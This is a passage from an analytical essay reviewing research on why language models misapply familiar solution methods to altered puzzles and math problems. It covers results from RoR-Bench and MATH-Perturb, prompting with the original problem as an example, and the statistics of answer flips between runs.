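Yan and colleagues tested whether models were treating the changes as typos and correcting them. Before each problem, they added a "Forced Correct" prompt, which guarantees that the problem contains no mistakes and tells the model to follow the literal wording. The average drop in accuracy shrank only from 52 percentage points to 47. o1 benefited more than most, rising from 29.87% to 41.01% on the altered problems, which recovered about a fifth of what it had lost. DeepSeek-R1 gained less than four points.

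The guarantee also lowered scores on the original problems, by about three points on average. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 82% to 44% because it became too literal. Asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that the problem didn't define "fair" and so had no answer.

The prompt isn't a perfect test of the objection, because a model can ignore the guarantee. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. So models sometimes dismiss a condition as a mistake even when it's hard to see what else the user could have meant, and correcting the supposed mistake is then no longer sensible.

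Typo correction is most plausible as an explanation for failures on the problems with no solution, since a question like "when will they meet?" implies that they do. The guarantee roughly doubled o1's score on these problems, to 27%, and raised GPT-4.5's from 13% to 31%. When the prompt also included an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 reached 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%. Some models can evidently recognise an unsolvable problem but treat problems as solvable by default.

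The objection is weaker for the unpuzzles, because many of the edits don't look like mistakes. Nobody would read 15 chameleons as a misprint for 13. In another unpuzzle, four people and their supplies have to cross a river in a boat that can carry 300 kg, up from 100 kg in the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, got 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then said they couldn't all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg, and worked out a plan with five crossings. The plan puts two people weighing a combined 170 kg in the boat, so the model had accepted the new limit but still used the old method of ferrying people back and forth.

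A model that suspects a typo could still say so. A user who meant the odd condition would then know to ask again, but has no warning if the model confidently answers a different question. For the drifting boat problem, o1 calculated the distance directly from the boat's speed and didn't mention the drifting in the thinking that OpenAI displayed.

### Ambiguous questions and human solvers

Some altered problems allow more than one answer. One unpuzzle has a man in the dark with blue, black and red socks, and asks how many he must take out "to have one sock for each foot". The listed answer is 2. o1 answered 4, which is reasonable if the socks have to match. (The original puzzle asks how many socks he must take out to guarantee a black pair when 38 of the 53 are blue or red. Its printed answer is 38, but the correct answer is 40.) To avoid the ambiguity in the English two-cars problem, Yan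 and colleagues tried a version in which the car in the east drives east and the car in the west drives west, and o1 still got it wrong.

Other researchers have tried to remove ambiguity from whole collections of puzzles. Fascendini and colleagues found that some of their edited riddles could be answered with a trick, so they accepted any answer that made logical sense, and the 50.7% average includes those answers. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) reworded an altered puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer that they hadn't intended. When people marked the answers to the resulting 149 variations of 25 classic puzzles, o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%, although the leading models were close to perfect on the classics. The old method still works on some of these variations, but ambiguity is unlikely to explain scores this low.

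Yan and colleagues acknowledge that brain teasers often trick people too, but they don't report how people did on RoR-Bench. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 adults. Unlike the models, the adults solved more of the edited riddles (80.5%) than the real ones (50.5%). The question "How is this possible?" can lead both people and models to look for a trick, but people proposed one for only 12% of the edited riddles, compared with 50% for the models.

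Fascendini and colleagues also consider a more general form of the typo defence, which holds that assuming a trick is statistically rational because nearly everything written like a riddle has one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this particular question needs a trick. The defence may well explain where the habit comes from, but an assumption that is usually correct is still wrong when the question's text rules it out.

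*Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2024) compares students with models on ordinary mathematics problems and on versions with added traps, such as asking for the integer solution of x² + x = 3, which has none. Without warning, 43 science and engineering students were each given one ordinary problem and one unrelated trap problem. They got 97.6% of the ordinary problems and 83.8% of the trap problems right. On the trap problems, an early version of o1 scored 67.7% through OpenAI's website but only 38.1% through its API, and GPT-4 scored about 36%.

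Students who missed the trap got a second try after a hint that the problem might contain one, which raised the total who found it to 95.1%. A similar warning in the prompt raised GPT-4's score only to about 50%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 19% to 41%. The students were a small group from top universities, so other people might do less well.

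## Why would a model use a method that no longer fits?

Malek and colleagues' results with reworded puzzles indicate that familiar wording causes part of the failure, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Several lines of research offer explanations. Most of their experiments used other tasks, such as ciphers, sums and equations, so extending the results to misapplied procedures requires some conjecture.

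### Common tasks and rare tasks

One explanation is based on how often a task appears in the training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly when the shift was one place and 76% when it was three, but only 2% when it was two. A shift of two is no harder than a shift of three, but it is much rarer in web text because people explaining ciphers tend to use a shift of one or Julius Caesar's shift of three.

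GPT-4 had apparently hardly learned the rare task and guessed at plausible English instead. It decoded one sentence, "Well, if they don't come, so be it", as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It doesn't seem to have been applying the wrong shift, because a shift of one or three would have produced gibberish.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a misapplied procedure. They asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. The number after 18 is 20, and 25 + 36 makes 62 instead of 61. Anyone who carries at ten out of habit will get many of these sums wrong. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. In a separate check, it gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so it did know something about the system. But the scores don't show how many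 of the wrong sums were the base-10 answers, so some of the errors may have been ordinary slips in an unfamiliar system.

Both results come from models without the long chains of thought of later ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on an early version of o1. The difference in performance between common and rare versions of a task nearly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1 sorted ordinary lists of words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well. When every word began with the letter *i*, so that it had to compare later letters, it did better at alphabetical order, the more common task. It also formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more thinking tokens (words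 or fragments of words) for the rarer task of using second letters.

These comparisons can't prove that frequency is the cause, because common and rare tasks may differ in other ways. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled the frequency. They invented two tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, including comparing two tokens on a hidden ranking of 100, and mixed examples into the training text of OLMo, a series of open models. Across training runs that differed only in how often the examples appeared, larger models learned the rare versions much better than smaller ones. The models also learned common tasks before rare ones.

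Giving a model one example in every batch of training text also worked better than giving it 100 in every hundredth batch, although the total was the same. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to interference. In a small model, adjustments that improve predictions of common text undo what the model has just learned about the rare task before it sees the next example, whereas a larger model has room to keep both.

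This is good experimental evidence that frequency affects whether a model learns a task at all. But a model that misapplies a method may well have learned the alternative too, as the gains from rewording the unpuzzles suggest. Frequency would explain those errors only if it also affected which of two learned methods the model uses, and that remains a conjecture.

Testing this explanation would mean counting how often each method appears in the training text, which is rarely possible. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), which looks up how common a problem's tokens are in a model's training text, names only two families of models, OLMo and Pythia, whose training text is fully open and indexed. Pythia solves fewer than 5% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, a standard test, so it is of little use for studying reasoning.

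### An illustration with invented odds

A model could take a changed word into account and still choose the old method. Suppose that among the training problems that resemble the one in the prompt, 99 call for method M for every one that calls for method N. Suppose also that the changed word is 20 times as likely to appear in a problem that calls for N as in one that calls for M. The odds would still favour M by 99 to 20, or about five to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

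Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two by multiplying the odds:

(99/1) × (1/20) = 4.95

The odds are still 4.95 to 1 in favour of M, a probability of about 83%. N becomes more likely than M only if the word favours N by more than 99 to 1.

If a second changed word favoured N just as strongly and independently of the first, the odds would fall to 99/400 and the probability of M to about 20%. This may be why o1 detected the change in the drifting-boat problem only when two words indicated it. But a single problem is weak evidence, and two words for the same thing are hardly independent.

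McCoy and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that an answer's general frequency shouldn't matter when only one answer fits the input. If the cars are driving apart, for example, adding their speeds is wrong, however many other problems call for it. But a model's estimate of how well each answer fits is imperfect, so several answers remain candidates and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually carry out the calculation, only that they should behave similarly to a system that did.

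### Many narrow rules instead of one algorithm

Another explanation concerns how the network computes its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four open models as they completed arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models had neither learned a general algorithm, like the column subtraction taught in schools, nor memorised the answers.

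A small number of neurons, the simple units that make up the network, did most of the arithmetic. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the sums right. Most of these neurons acted as narrow rules. One was strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. No single rule produces 158, but many rules each raise its score a little, and together they put it ahead of the other numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

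To test whether the rules produced the answers, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the sums the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. When they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum, accuracy fell much further.

They also found that the sums the model got wrong had more matching rules on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules wasn't the problem. But the rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker in the sums it got wrong. The model can make this kind of error without any faulty step, because its answer depends on the rules' total support, which can be higher for a wrong number than for the correct one.

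If models choose between solution methods in a similar way, it is easy to explain why they misapply them. Two cars, two cities and the question of when they meet would each add support for dividing the distance by the sum of the speeds. The word "away" would count against that method, but only as one contribution among several. Such a mechanism would have no step for checking whether the method is valid for the problem.

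Extending Nikankin and colleagues' findings on arithmetic to the choice of a solution method is conjecture. They studied sums that a model completes in a single token, whereas choosing a method can take a reasoning model hundreds of tokens. Their models also treated a number such as 226 as one token, and they note that a model that reads digits separately might work differently. They defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns that people can recognise.

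Huang and colleagues cite this work in *MATH-Perturb* and suggest that such rules could let a model handle simple perturbations without understanding why the method works. The rules would fail when the problem needs a different pattern of reasoning. They didn't look inside the models they tested, so their results are consistent with this account but don't confirm it.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes training models first on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Different algorithms improved different reasoning skills. This fits the idea that models acquire skills piecemeal, but it doesn't show that these skills are as narrow as the rules for arithmetic.

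### Methods learned from documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find the documents from which models learn their methods. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and five million documents from the models' training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

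Measuring a document's influence exactly would mean removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the answer changed. That would take far too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the influence by calculating how much a slight increase in each document's weight during training would raise or lower the probability of the model's answer. To check the estimates, they removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from the training data for a smaller-scale task. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

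For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they were somewhere in the five million documents. Those influential documents tended to demonstrate a method instead, often in code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to other slope questions, even when the numbers differed.

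Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply methods learned from many documents instead of retrieving stored answers. This is evidence of generalisation, because a model that has learned to divide the change in height by the change in horizontal distance can find slopes it has never seen. Misapplying a method requires the same ability, since the model must use the method beyond the examples it learned from, on a new problem where the method is invalid.

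Whether a model uses a method that no longer fits depends on what else it learned from the documents that teach the method. A textbook usually states the conditions under which a method works before showing how to use it. But nearly every worked example satisfies those conditions, so a model can predict the steps well without learning to check them. This explanation is also conjecture, because Ruis and colleagues chose types of question that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and the method was always valid. They could test it by applying the same technique to a problem modified so that the method no longer fits. If documents that teach the original method were the main influence on the wrong answer, that would be much stronger evidence for the link.

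The skills can also carry over to quite different material. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on abstract data generated by algorithms later learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics. Developers have good reason to want such wide transfer, so they can't simply prevent it to stop models from misapplying methods.

### Memorising and reasoning in the same model

A model can both memorise and reason. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) examines this with puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he and Jacob are both knights, and Jacob says that they are the same kind. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so Oliver is the other kind, a knight. Oliver is a knight in either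 case, so his statement is true and both are knights.

The experimenters can change part or all of a statement in a knights-and-knaves puzzle and compute the new answer automatically. For example, if Oliver had said that he was a knight and Jacob a knave, that would have been the solution. Further training on such puzzles made models memorise them, as their failures on altered copies showed, but it also improved their reasoning on puzzles they hadn't seen. A model that shows signs of memorisation may therefore also have learned something more general.

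These edits differ from the ones in the two-cars problem because trying every combination of knights and knaves solves both the original and the altered puzzle. They are therefore simple perturbations. The experiment shows that memorised answers can exist alongside a general method, but it doesn't test whether a model uses that method on problems where the method fails.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) distinguishes the two more exactly by defining a context length, *c*, as the number of most recent tokens needed to work out which tokens can validly come next. If *c* is small, each step depends only on the last line or so, and the model can learn to reason step by step. If *c* is large, the next token depends on much of the preceding text, and the model has to rely on that text's resemblance to patterns seen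 in training.

Their argument treats every possible written solution as a route through a network of links. Each point in the network is a stretch of *c* tokens, and each link adds one more token. A new solution counts as covered if every link in it has appeared in at least one training solution, even if no training solution used all of them together. For a network with |*E*| links, their first theorem gives a limit on *P*, the average number of randomly chosen training solutions needed to cover all but a fraction *ε* of the routes:

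*P* ≤ |*E*|/*ε*

With 1,000 links, for example, covering 95% of the routes takes at most 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 training solutions on average, no matter how many routes there are. This is because, as long as more than 5% of the routes are uncovered, a random solution has more than a 5% chance of being one of them. Each time that happens, it adds at least one new link, and this can happen at most 1,000 times.

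A second theorem shows that, in certain networks, the number of routes can grow far faster than the number of links. A model could then learn a manageable number of small steps and combine them into a huge number of solutions. The theorems concern what the training data covers and don't show that a model will learn it. But in experiments with small models, the number of training solutions needed grew roughly in line with the number of links.

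Nadgir and colleagues then trained three versions of a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. The first wrote out the current equation after every operation, which keeps *c* small. The second wrote only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", so it had to keep track of the equation without writing it down. The third gave the answer directly. The first version got 97.3% of new equations right, the second 58.7% and the third 56.4%, so writing steps without the intermediate equations was barely more accurate than writing no steps. In the second version, 16.6% of the correct answers followed incorrect reasoning.

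Step-by-step reasoning also had a weakness. When Nadgir and colleagues replaced the current equation with one from a different problem, the version with small *c* tended to solve the new equation and ignore the earlier reasoning. It had learned to do this because the latest equation normally contains everything it needs.

These results suggest two ways a model could misapply a procedure. It might recognise a familiar problem and produce the familiar solution, as we would expect if it relied on pattern recognition. Or it might set up the original problem instead of the modified one, then reason correctly from there. The second possibility would explain why the arithmetic in a misapplied procedure is so often right. But this is an inference from the experiments with equations, because Nadgir and colleagues didn't test problems altered so that the usual method fails.

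### Failing to notice the change, or overriding it

A model could use the old method because it missed the changed condition, or because it detected the change and used the method anyway. In the illustration, a model that misses the changed word still chooses M 99% of the time, while one that takes it into account chooses M 83% of the time. Both would usually be wrong, so a single score doesn't distinguish them well.

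Repeated attempts would help if the model chose between methods at random in these proportions. The model that misses the word would have about a 95% chance of failing five times in a row, compared with about 40% for the other model. But a model that always picks the likelier method would fail every time in both cases.

Some examples clearly involve more than a failure to read the problem. The model that took the Tower of Hanoi disclaimer for a typo had noticed it and dismissed it. In the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the change into account but misunderstood what it required. o1 left the drifting out of its solution to the drifting-boat problem, which looks more like a failure to notice.

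Asking a model separately about the changed condition can rule out some explanations. Wu and colleagues did this to check that models understood base 9, and a researcher could similarly ask which way the cars are travelling. But the question itself draws attention to the direction, so a correct answer shows that the model can understand the condition without showing that it registered the condition while solving the problem. Wu and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because they asked most of their check questions in separate prompts.

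Yan and colleagues' "Forced Correct" prompt helped o1 somewhat, as one would expect if the model had been overriding odd conditions as typos. But the prompt's instruction to follow the literal wording may also have made o1 notice conditions it would otherwise have missed, so this result is also ambiguous. Comparing a prompt that only repeats the changed condition with one that only says the problem contains no mistakes would better separate the two explanations.

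The written reasoning provides another test. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a model as having changed its mind only if the text explicitly signals reconsideration and the model also revises its plan, for instance by switching method or rejecting an earlier idea. Applied to modified problems, this rule would separate solutions that mention the new condition and change course from those that mention it and carry on as before. The second group would be candidates for overriding. Solutions that never mention the condition are harder to classify, because the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as the equations experiment showed.

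Researchers could also look for the difference inside the model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activity on prompts that call for reasoning with its activity on prompts that call for recalled facts. The average difference gives a direction, which they use to classify responses as closer to reasoning or to memorisation. This is probably the wrong distinction for detecting misapplied methods, because a misapplied method can involve several steps of correct mathematics and may well be classified as reasoning.

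A more direct test would borrow the technique that Nikankin and colleagues used to find the parts of a model responsible for arithmetic. They recorded the activity of one part while the model processed one sum, inserted it while the model processed another, and measured how the answer changed. Researchers could do the same with the original and modified versions of the two-cars problem. If the activity barely differed between "towards" and "away", the model would have failed to register the change. If the activity differed clearly but swapping it didn't change which method the model used, the model would have registered the direction without using it to choose a method.

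## Does showing the model the original problem and its solution help or hurt?

One simple experiment is to put the original problem and its solution just above the modified problem in the prompt. The model can then compare the two problems, which may make the changed condition easier to spot, but it could also copy the old method from the solution.

Huang and colleagues tested this on all 18 of their models by including the original problem and its full solution in each prompt as the only in-context example. They expected that on the hard set the example could help by supplying mathematics that the modified problem still needs, or hurt by misleading the model into treating the two problems as the same.

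The original solution to the round-table problem could both help and hurt. It starts by choosing the middle person, which the hard version also requires. But it ends in 1/12, which is wrong for the hard version and is the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave even without an example.

The table gives the percentage of the 279 problems that seven of the models got right.

| Model | Simple, no example | Simple, with original | Hard, no example | Hard, with original |
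|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.98 | 94.98 | 78.49 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.04 | 94.62 | 78.14 | 79.21 |
| o1-preview | 87.81 | 91.40 | 72.40 | 74.19 |
| GPT-4o | 62.01 | 77.06 | 39.43 | 43.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.42 | 83.15 | 38.71 | 49.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.54 | 36.56 | 10.04 | 10.75 |
| MetaMath-13B | 7.53 | 11.11 | 5.73 | 3.58 |

Every model but o1-mini improved on the simple set, where the model only has to repeat the steps of the original solution with new numbers. o1-mini's score didn't change on either set. GPT-4o gained 15.1 points on the simple set and 3.6 on the hard set, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 24.7 and 10.8. Averaged over all 18 models, the gain was 10.4 points on the simple set and 2.0 on the hard set.

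Twelve models scored higher on the hard set when shown the original problem and its solution, three scored the same and three scored lower. The three that scored lower are small models specialised in mathematics, and the largest loss was six problems.

Models can still get a problem wrong when the prompt contains a valid method. Given the solution to the original problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 47 of the simple problems and GPT-4o missed 64. So many of the remaining errors on the hard set must also be ordinary mistakes.

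### Counting the flips

These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that giving models the original problem and its solution as an example amplifies the blind use of learned methods. The claim is based on a count of flips, the problems whose result changes when the example is added. With the example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 57 hard problems that it had failed without one, and failed 27 that it had solved. The net gain of 30 problems raised its score by 10.8 points. o1-mini had 24 flips in each direction, so its score stayed the same even though 48 results changed.

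Huang and colleagues call flips from wrong to correct the helpful effect and flips from correct to wrong the misleading effect. They report that the misleading effect was larger in large models, where it made up 18% to 40% of the errors with the example, than in small ones, where it made up 4% to 15%. But small models fail most of the hard set with or without an example, so any group of flips will be a small share of their errors. Only problems that a model solved without the example can flip from correct to wrong, and as a share of those problems, the misleading effect is larger in small models.

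| Model | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Solved without the example | Share of those lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 24 | 24 | 219 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20 | 17 | 218 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 31 | 110 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 27 | 108 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 18 | 28 | 64% |
| MetaMath-13B | 5 | 11 | 16 | 69% |

When shown an example, the three reasoning models failed 8% to 11% of the hard problems they had solved without one, and the nine small models failed 42% to 69%. So these results don't suggest that stronger models are easier to mislead. The percentages probably overstate the effect of the example, because the models would have failed some of these problems if retested without it.

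### How many flips would chance produce?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard round-table problem in half of 20 attempts with the same prompt. At that rate, there is a one in four chance that the first of two attempts would be right and the second wrong, and the same chance of the reverse. If the second prompt had contained an example, the count above would have included the first outcome as a misleading effect and the reverse as a helpful one, even if the example made no difference.

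More generally, suppose a model solves problem *i* with pass rate *pᵢ*. The chance that it succeeds on one run and fails on an identical second run is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Adding these up over the whole set gives the number of flips to expect in each direction when nothing has changed:

expected flips each way = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The number of flips expected from chance in each direction depends on how the pass rates are spread across problems. If o1-mini either always or never solved each problem, it would be zero. For a given average score, it is largest when every problem has the same pass rate. For o1-mini on the hard set, that rate would be 78.5%, giving 279 × 0.785 × 0.215, or about 47 flips. The 24 flips observed in each direction lie between these limits, so they could all be due to the example or all be due to chance. The same is true of the other 17 models, none of which had more flips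 from correct to wrong than the maximum expected from chance.

Running the set twice without the example and counting the flips would show how many to expect by chance. Huang and colleagues don't report such a control. They also don't give the temperature for these 18 models, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Their project's website gives temperatures only for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which aren't among the 18. Both ran at 0.6, where answers vary from one run to the next.

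The version published in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the claim in its abstract. A plain-language summary on the conference's website covers the drop in scores and the blind use of old methods, but not the in-context experiment.

Huang and colleagues collected data that could supply the control. To study the value of extra attempts, they had o1-mini attempt each problem eight separate times and plotted how often at least one of *k* attempts was right. At least one of two attempts is right if the first is right, or if the first is wrong and the second is right. The second case has probability *p*(1 − *p*), the same as a chance flip. The expected number of flips is therefore 279 times the rise in the curve between one attempt and two.

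For chance to explain all 24 flips, a second attempt would have to raise o1-mini's score on the hard set by 8.6 points, to about 87%. That would require about 128 problems to be as unstable as the floor equation, which o1-mini solved in 15 of 20 attempts. This is nearly half the set, so I suspect chance explains many of the flips but not all.

The difference between the two flip counts is more reliable than either count alone. If the example raises a problem's pass rate from *p* to *q*, the expected flips are *q*(1 − *p*) from wrong to correct and *p*(1 − *q*) from correct to wrong. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *q* − *p*, so flips due to chance cancel out on average. If the example made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to go in either direction.

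For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 of 84 flips were helpful. A fair coin would give a result that lopsided less than once in 500 tries, so the gain is almost certainly real. GPT-4o's 41 helpful flips out of 72 could easily be chance, and so could the losses of the three small models that did worse. Across all 18 models, 509 flips were helpful and 410 were harmful.

The data therefore indicate that showing the original problem and its solution helped at least one model overall and didn't clearly hurt any overall. It may still have hurt performance on particular problems, but the data don't establish how much.

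The abstract's claim could still be true in a narrower sense. An example might lead to more misapplied procedures but prevent a larger number of other errors, so the score would still rise. Checking this requires sorting the errors made with the example by cause. Huang and colleagues did this for a sample of the errors made without the example, but don't report doing it for those made with it.

The example also widened the difference between the simple and hard scores for every model except o1-mini. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it grew from 19.7 points to 33.7. Both scores rose, but the simple score rose more, and the example could be said to amplify the difference only in that sense.

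### A random example instead

Any worked example makes the prompt longer and demonstrates a style of solution. To separate these effects from those of the original problem and solution, Huang and colleagues also gave 15 of the models a randomly chosen problem and solution from the same branch of mathematics.

On the hard set, 14 of the 15 models scored higher when shown the original problem and its solution than when shown a random example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.5% with the original and 40.9% with a random example, GPT-4o 43.0% and 37.3%, and o1-mini 78.5% and 76.0%. The exception was MetaMath-13B, which solved 15 problems with a random example and 10 with the original. On the simple set, all 15 models scored higher with the original.

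Thirteen of the 15 models scored lower on the hard set with a random example than with no example, by as much as 7.2 points for the small NuminaMath-7B. The drop for o1-mini was 2.5 points, or seven problems, which is small enough to be chance. Still, the overall pattern suggests that merely having a worked example in the prompt lowers scores, and that the content of the original problem and solution usually makes up for it.

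This comparison goes against the idea that a closely matching example is especially harmful. The method in a random example usually doesn't fit the question either, but the two problems look so different that the model is unlikely to confuse them. If the original problem's main effect were to cause confusion, models should have done better with the random example. But o1-mini is the only reasoning model in the comparison, and its difference of seven problems is too small to support much of a conclusion about reasoning models in general.

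### The same experiment on RoR-Bench

In MATH-Perturb, the original solution can supply some of the extra mathematics that the hard version needs. The problems in RoR-Bench are mostly elementary, so there is less room for that kind of help. To test whether models would notice the difference between the original problem and the altered version, Yan and colleagues placed the original and its answer first, introducing them only as an example.

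When the prompt included the original problem and its solution, the nine highlighted models scored an average of 5.2 points higher on altered problems. o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, gained the most at its high setting, going from 24.9% to 35.7%. o1 went from 29.9% to 38.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 22.7% to 28.4%. When the prompt also contained the "Forced Correct" guarantee that the wording was accurate, the average gain was 12.5 points, and o1 reached 49.4%.

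The guarantee accounts for most of that larger gain. Alone, it raised the same nine scores by 7.9 points, and adding the original raised them by about 4.6 more. The original raised them by a similar amount, 5.2 points, without the guarantee, so the two seem to help in largely separate ways.

The nine models are also a favourable selection. Across all 25 entries in the full results, showing the original problem and its solution raised scores by an average of 2.7 points, or 7.8 with the guarantee. The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long reasoning is probably a copying error, because it matches DeepSeek-V3's figures exactly in every column that involves examples. Of the other 24 entries, 20 improved with the original and four got slightly worse. The largest loss was 1.4 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash with long reasoning.

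Chance is less of a concern here than in MATH-Perturb because each score averages five attempts at every problem. But Yan and colleagues report only averages, so if an example helped on some problems and hurt on others, their results would show only the net effect.

The low starting point also limits how much harm the experiment could detect. Without an example, o1 already failed about 70% of the altered problems. If it always gets a problem wrong, showing it the old method might make it even more likely to use that method, but this wouldn't lower its average score.

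Some of the gain may not come from comparing the two versions. Showing the model a single unrelated altered problem with its correct answer raised the nine scores by 3.8 points, nearly as much as showing it the original did. This example contains no information about what has changed in the problem being asked, but it may prompt the model to check for trick questions, an advantage that the original lacks.

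The models failed most of the altered problems even when they could see both versions. In one pair of problems, four people must cross a river within 17 minutes, using a single swimming ring that at most two can share. Alone, they take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, and two people crossing together move at the slower swimmer's speed. In the original solution, the two fastest cross, the fastest brings the ring back, the two slowest cross, the second fastest brings the ring back, and the two fastest cross again, which takes 2 + 1 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 17 minutes.

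The altered version adds that only people who can't swim need the ring, and that the first three can swim. Nobody has to bring it back, so everyone can cross at once in 10 minutes. Even with the original problem as an example, o1's answer to an English translation of the problem still had someone carry the ring back.

Yan and colleagues present this as a failure, but the old plan breaks none of the new rules and still takes 17 minutes, so strictly it answers the question. Like the people who overlooked the short cuts in the water-jar test, o1 applied a procedure correctly but missed an easier solution.

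### Worked examples and reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1's gain on RoR-Bench is surprising given its developer's advice. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek tests the model without worked examples, out of concern that the standard ones may lower its scores. It also reports that OpenAI advises against prompting its own reasoning models with demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning or requests for it.

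One explanation is that the standard examples are too poor. People wrote them for earlier, weaker models, and a reasoning model may produce better solutions on its own. Wang and colleagues tested this by supplying better examples. They picked the problems whose questions were most similar to the one being asked from a collection of 114,000 solved problems, and used the long chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 had written for them.

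All five models tested still did worse on both tests when shown examples. The models were three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that developers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%.

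The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so a 6-point loss is about two problems. But the losses are consistent across models and grow with more examples, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Wang and colleagues chose their examples for similarity, without checking whether the methods fitted. Some methods may have been suitable and others not, and the overall loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. The evidence that models misapplied the examples' methods comes from individual solutions.

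In the clearest of these, the question concerns eight people choosing from sixteen chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides, which means two people may sit together but three may not. The example's solution involved a rule against adjacent pairs. With this example in the prompt, the model replaced the condition in the question with "no two are adjacent". Only 9 sets of chairs satisfy that stricter rule, while 2,907 satisfy the real one.

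Wang and colleagues' other illustration is less convincing. The question asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example also used the digits 1 to 8, and split them into two groups that each added up to about 18. The model then stated that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions. They present this as a misapplied shortcut that ignores the rule for divisibility by 11.

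The statement is correct. A number is divisible by 11 when the difference between its two sums of alternating digits is a multiple of 11. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits from 1 to 8 always add up to between 10 and 26. Both sums must therefore be 18. Although this step is correct, the model may have copied the number without justifying it, and it still had to ensure that the last digit was even.

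Length is another possible cause of the losses. Three chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 fill much more of a prompt than the short solutions in MATH-Perturb. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model easily breaks down, even producing nonsense, when its input or its own reasoning becomes too long. It also found that the model readily follows the prompt when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. Either tendency could make an example harmful. Comparing similar examples with unrelated ones of the same length, as Huang and colleagues did with short solutions, would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of following the prompt.

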